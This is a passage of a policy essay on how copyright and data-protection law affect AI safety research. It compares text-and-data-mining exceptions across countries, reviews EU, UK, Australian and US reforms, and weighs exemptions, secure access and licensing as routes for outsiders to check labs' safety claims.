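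A company might instead rely on a legal obligation as its basis for processing the data. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Digital Services Act will soon require something similar of ChatGPT. Both laws let companies choose their methods, so a company would struggle to argue that a general duty to reduce risk obliges it to scan every private conversation. Legitimate interests are usually a safer basis.

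Neither basis is enough for the distress monitor. Flagging someone as suicidal produces information about their health, and the Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal such facts only indirectly. The company therefore also needs to meet one of the conditions for processing special-category data, which do not include legitimate interests. It could ask for explicit consent, although the people it most wants to protect may refuse. The condition for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Otherwise the company has to find an EU or national law that authorises the processing on grounds of substantial public interest.

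Lawmakers have written such permissions for bias correction in the AI Act and for abuse-image testing in Britain. No equivalent EU-wide permission seems to exist for detecting suicidal users. A company that runs such a monitor across the EU may therefore have to justify it under the laws of 27 countries, even though the university study showed that it works.

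## Would wider exemptions help safety research, and at whose cost?

If research exemptions matter, countries with looser copyright rules should produce more of the research that depends on copying. Several studies have tested this for data mining and for scholarly publishing in general, but none appears to measure the effect on AI safety research.

### Comparing countries

In a preliminary 2015 paper, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé compared 42 large economies between 1992 and 2014. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic journals, and found 18,441 articles with "data mining" as a topic, fewer than one in a thousand of all articles published. They then classified each country's law by whether an academic with lawful access to a work could mine it without asking the owner.

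| Could academics mine without permission? | Examples | Country-years | Data-mining articles per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Most of the EU | 528 | 0.54 |
| Probably not | India, Australia | 162 | 0.67 |
| Probably | United States, Taiwan since 2003 | 71 | 1.64 |
| Yes | Japan since 2010, UK in 2014 | 6 | 0.60 |

Countries that probably allowed mining published about 1.5 more data-mining articles per thousand than countries that did not, even after the researchers adjusted for income, population, the rule of law and each country's total research output. The journal version, *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (2021), reached the same conclusion and called it strong evidence that exceptions promote data-mining research.

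The evidence for specific research exemptions is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The "probably" group consists mostly of places with American-style fair use. Japan and the UK, which had statutory mining exceptions, did hardly better than the countries that banned mining. The researchers point out that those laws were too new to have had their full effect, and six observations are too few to settle the question.

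Fair use countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to copyright. The researchers had no usable data on funding for data mining or on academic culture, and the United States has a large computing industry. Their search also counted papers that propose new mining methods, and those papers may not use anyone else's text.

They also found less data mining in countries with a stronger rule of law, and concluded that strict copyright holds research back most where people obey it. The 2015 figures give this little support. The estimated link was almost as strong in countries that probably allowed mining (a coefficient of −0.60) as in countries that didn't (−0.64), so copyright probably explains little of it.

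*The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output* (Palmedo, 2017) found that scientists published more papers and books in the years after their countries adopted stronger research exceptions, especially in lower-income countries. The order of events makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but a government that improves its copyright law may also be increasing its research budget at the same time.

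These results may not carry over to AI safety. Much safety research takes place inside companies, and outsiders often lack access to the model or the chats, and no copyright exemption provides that access. Even for text, permission may not be the main obstacle. For *Beyond the Exception*, Ong (2025) interviewed six librarians, licensing officers, lawyers and publishing staff in the United States, Britain and Singapore. They reported that uncertainty about digital locks and contracts stopped projects more often than doubts about whether the analysis was legal. This was a problem even in Singapore, whose exception is among the broadest in the world.

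Larger numbers circulate in the policy debate, but they concern commercial AI, and interested companies paid for most of them:

- CCIA's *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), from a technology trade association, estimated that Britain could lose 17% to 38% of its AI investment for 2025 without a commercial mining exception.
- Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* (2026), which CCIA's European arm and Google commissioned, put €600 billion of Europe's AI opportunity at stake. It left out mining for scientific research.
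- Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a Lisbon Council brief that Meta paid for, estimated that the EU's opt-out system preserves €942 billion in potential GDP by 2035, compared with a system that required permission for every work.

The result of Biga's comparison depends largely on its assumption that a permission system would slow AI development substantially. Publishers also commission research, and hired the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to criticise several of the industry studies, as CCIA complains in *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026).

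### The European Union's copyright review

The European Commission ran a consultation on copyright from 29 September to 3 November 2026. Scientific research was one of its four subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The responses might lead to a new copyright reform, according to Europeana Foundation's *Copyright office hours* (2026), but the Commission has not yet proposed one.

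In its response, Creative Commons requested a wider research exception that would let laboratories in Munich and Vienna share a corpus without checking two national laws. It also proposed an EU registry of opt-outs, which would help a company's safety team find out which newspapers it may copy.

Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for libraries and researchers, hopes the planned European Research Area Act, a law on research funding, mobility and cooperation, will bring quicker progress on research exceptions. In September, *It's Good to Be Back (But It's Going to Be Busy…)* (Wyber, 2026) warned of a late push to move these exceptions out of the Act and into later copyright legislation.

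Legal scholars have made similar demands. Two articles listed by IViR, the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, call for a general research exemption and a European Research Freedom Act. Sganga, Geiger and colleagues point out in *An EU Copyright Framework for Research* that the EU's own research agenda for 2022 to 2024 promised a copyright framework "fit for research". In 2024, a study for the Commission documented a wide range of obstacles.

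ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, based on interviews with universities, heritage institutions and publishers, attributes researchers' difficulties to legal uncertainty and inconsistent practice rather than to the exception itself. Its interviewees were unsure whether subscriptions or free web pages count as lawful access. Some contracts forbid mining even though Article 7 makes such terms unenforceable, and others require researchers to delete datasets that colleagues would need to reproduce the results. The paper recommends a clear definition of lawful access and stronger enforcement. These changes would help a university repeat another university's interpretability study, but wouldn't help an unaffiliated researcher.

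### Britain, Australia and the United States

The UK government consulted on AI and copyright from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). It had preferred a broad exception for commercial AI training with an opt-out, but in March 2026 it dropped that preference and decided not to reform copyright until it was confident of the effects (Compare the Cloud, *UK Government Unveils Copyright and AI Report in Major Policy Reset*). The House of Lords had just recommended licensing first and no commercial mining exception (HSF Kramer, *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*).

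The government does not appear to have reopened the question of a mining exception, so Section 29A stays as it is. It plans a separate consultation on digital replicas, AI imitations of people's faces and voices. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, asked when that overdue consultation would start and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright.

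A smaller British project, on the disclosure of training data, may be more useful to safety researchers. In August the government confirmed, in reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, that it would look at best practice in this area. If developers had to publish detailed lists of the works they used, researchers studying memorisation would know which books to test.

Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by July 2026 AI companies, including Anthropic, were linking billions in data-centre investment to a copyright exemption, and the governing Labor party was split. In September the press obtained the government's confidential options on AI copyright, according to *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026).

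The government has published no bill, so most public descriptions come from opponents. Digital Creators Coalition (2026) lists three options:

- a statutory licence, under which the law permits a use in return for a fee
- extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society's deal also covers owners who are not its members
- licensing quotas, which News/Media Alliance (2026) describes as legal protection for developers that sign a set number of deals

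Australia's former competition chief urged the government to rely on negotiated licences or the courts, and warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). All of the options are for AI developers, so a university in Sydney that wanted to check a developer's model would still depend on Australia's narrower "fair dealing" rules, which Handke and colleagues thought probably did not cover data mining.

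In the United States, several bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the TRAIN Act, a bipartisan bill that would let copyright holders see a developer's training records to find out whether it used their work. Researchers who study memorisation need the same information, but the bill would give them no right to it unless they worked with a copyright holder.

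Other bills, including the COPIED Act and the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Unless the final wording exempted research, a university that retrained a model on novels to test a safety fix might be liable too. The White House wants Congress to leave fair use to the courts and to consider a voluntary system of collective licensing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

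### What rightsholders stand to lose

Rightsholders argue that a broad exemption would destroy an emerging licensing market, because developers that may use works without asking have little reason to pay for them. News/Media Alliance made this argument against the Australian plans, adding that opt-outs have failed in the EU and that requiring lawful access is a weak safeguard. The market argument is strong for commercial training, since even Advocate General Szpunar accepts that letting developers train for free would reduce licensing income.

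The objection that exemptions deprive rightsholders of licensing income is weaker for safety research, because a team that tests whether a model recites novels would not otherwise buy a training licence. Handke and colleagues also concluded in 2021 that the market for licensing data to academics for mining was failing. But some publishers do sell mining licences to universities, and a wider exemption would cost them that income.

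Publishers also fear that research exemptions will be used as a pretext for building products. ILP Lab considers this mostly a misconception, because Article 3 covers only non-commercial research by a narrow group of institutions and does not permit later commercial use. The LAION case supports this view because a company that uses LAION's links needs its own legal ground to copy the pictures.

But ILP Lab's reassurance depends on limits that Creative Commons wants to remove, including those on commercial use and on publishing a corpus. If a university posted a million passages from subscription journals, anyone could read them without paying, and an AI company could argue that it now had lawful access to them under Article 4. Publishers would have good reason to object. Lawmakers could meet most of the objection by letting researchers share a corpus with each other, under security rules,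 but not publish it.

### Why researchers don't simply buy licences

Asking every copyright owner for permission takes too long. If a study used passages from 20,000 books and each request took half an hour, the requests would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, not counting any fees.

Researchers also complain about paying repeatedly for the same works. Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, describes a system in which a university pays to read an article, an AI company pays to offer a service built on it, and the university pays again to use AI on the article it can already read. He reports that collecting societies told Swedish universities not to summarise other people's works with Microsoft's Copilot. Some publishers' contracts steer researchers to the publishers' own AI tools, which can record how researchers read and develop their ideas. Wyber campaigns for researchers,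 but ILP Lab's interviewees described the same contract problems.

The best reply is collective licensing, in which one contract covers thousands of works. It would suit a study that can use any large collection of articles. It suits memorisation research less well, because researchers need the particular books a model was trained on, and many of their authors may not belong to a collecting society.

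Researchers also worry that owners can refuse access to critics. The best-documented cases involve AI companies that closed testers' accounts, so this argument is stronger for models than for books. But publishers could have similar motives. A newspaper suing an AI company might not want to license its archive for a memorisation study, because a finding of little memorisation could help the defence, as it helped Meta in *Kadrey*. Under a statutory licence the owner could not refuse, but creators' groups oppose this because they would lose control over the price.

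### Could an outsider check a laboratory's claim?

Suppose an AI company claims that its new chatbot can't recite more than a few lines of any novel, and that its monitor detects 95% of users in distress. An outsider needs the books and the model to test the first claim, and the monitor and real chats, including those the monitor missed, to test the second. The table compares four ways to design the rules.

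| Design | Who could check | Claim about novels | Claim about distress | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by institution | Universities and similar bodies | Yes, if the weights are open | No | Publishers that sell mining licences |
| Exemption by purpose | Anyone doing genuine research | Yes, if the weights are open | No | Publishers, who must also police more users |
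| Secure access to data that stay put | Approved researchers | Yes, if the model is available there | Yes | Whoever runs the system, and users whose chats it holds |
| Licence | Anyone who can get a contract | Yes, if the owners and the company agree | Only if the company agrees | The researchers |

#### By institution

Article 3 and the American exemption for breaking locks on e-books both depend on where the researcher works. This helps publishers know who holds the copies. But Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), in *A deeper look into the EU Text and Data Mining exceptions*, consider the restriction to certain institutions a problem. It excludes retired engineers and perhaps nonprofit evaluators. Universities qualify, but one that relies on an AI company for computing power may be reluctant to embarrass it.

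#### By purpose

Japan's rule and Britain's section 29A depend on the researcher's purpose. A rule based on purpose that included commercial users would also let a rival company test the claim about novels, and the rival would have a strong motive to find mistakes. But publishers can't see a copier's purpose from outside and may have to sue to establish it.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk of false claims by requiring researchers to publish their methods and results, as the EDPB's draft on scientific research largely expects. A company's safety team could then qualify by letting outsiders see its work. Most countries are far from such a rule. Palmedo, Alvarenga and colleagues found in *Measuring Change in Copyright Exceptions for Text and Data Mining* that most national exceptions limit the users, the uses or the types of work, and that high-income countries have become only slightly more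 permissive over two decades.

A more basic weakness of exemptions, whether by institution or by purpose, is that they let a researcher copy what she can already reach but don't oblige an AI company to let her use its model or read its chats. A safe harbour would protect her account while she tested the chatbot from outside, but she still couldn't count the distressed users the monitor had missed.

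#### By secure access

Researchers can also work on material that never leaves a protected system. The HathiTrust Research Center initially did this by letting scholars run ready-made analysis programs on its library's scanned books. Ong recommends that universities and publishers build secure platforms that log what researchers do and let them combine material from several publishers. Because the copies stay in one place, publishers risk little, and a second team can run the same analysis on the same text.

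For checking claims about a company's chats, the value of such a system depends on who decides which researchers get in. Anthropic chose the outside groups that studied Claude conversations. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator decides, so a company cannot keep out an approved critic, but the process is slow and covers only the largest services. A rule that let a regulator admit researchers to a room where they could run the model and read the missed chats would allow the fullest check.

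It would also be the most intrusive for users, because nobody would ask the people in those chats for permission, and the researcher would have to read some of the chats to know whether the monitor was wrong.

#### By licence

Contracts can provide things that an exemption doesn't, such as clean files, a fast connection or staff who can answer questions. Ong suggests a short addendum to library licences that would allow automated analysis, guarantee workable access to the text, and let researchers share results that don't reproduce the works, such as word counts. This would help universities soon, without new legislation.

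Licences work badly when they come from the company whose claim is in doubt. That company has no duty to offer one, and it can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report.
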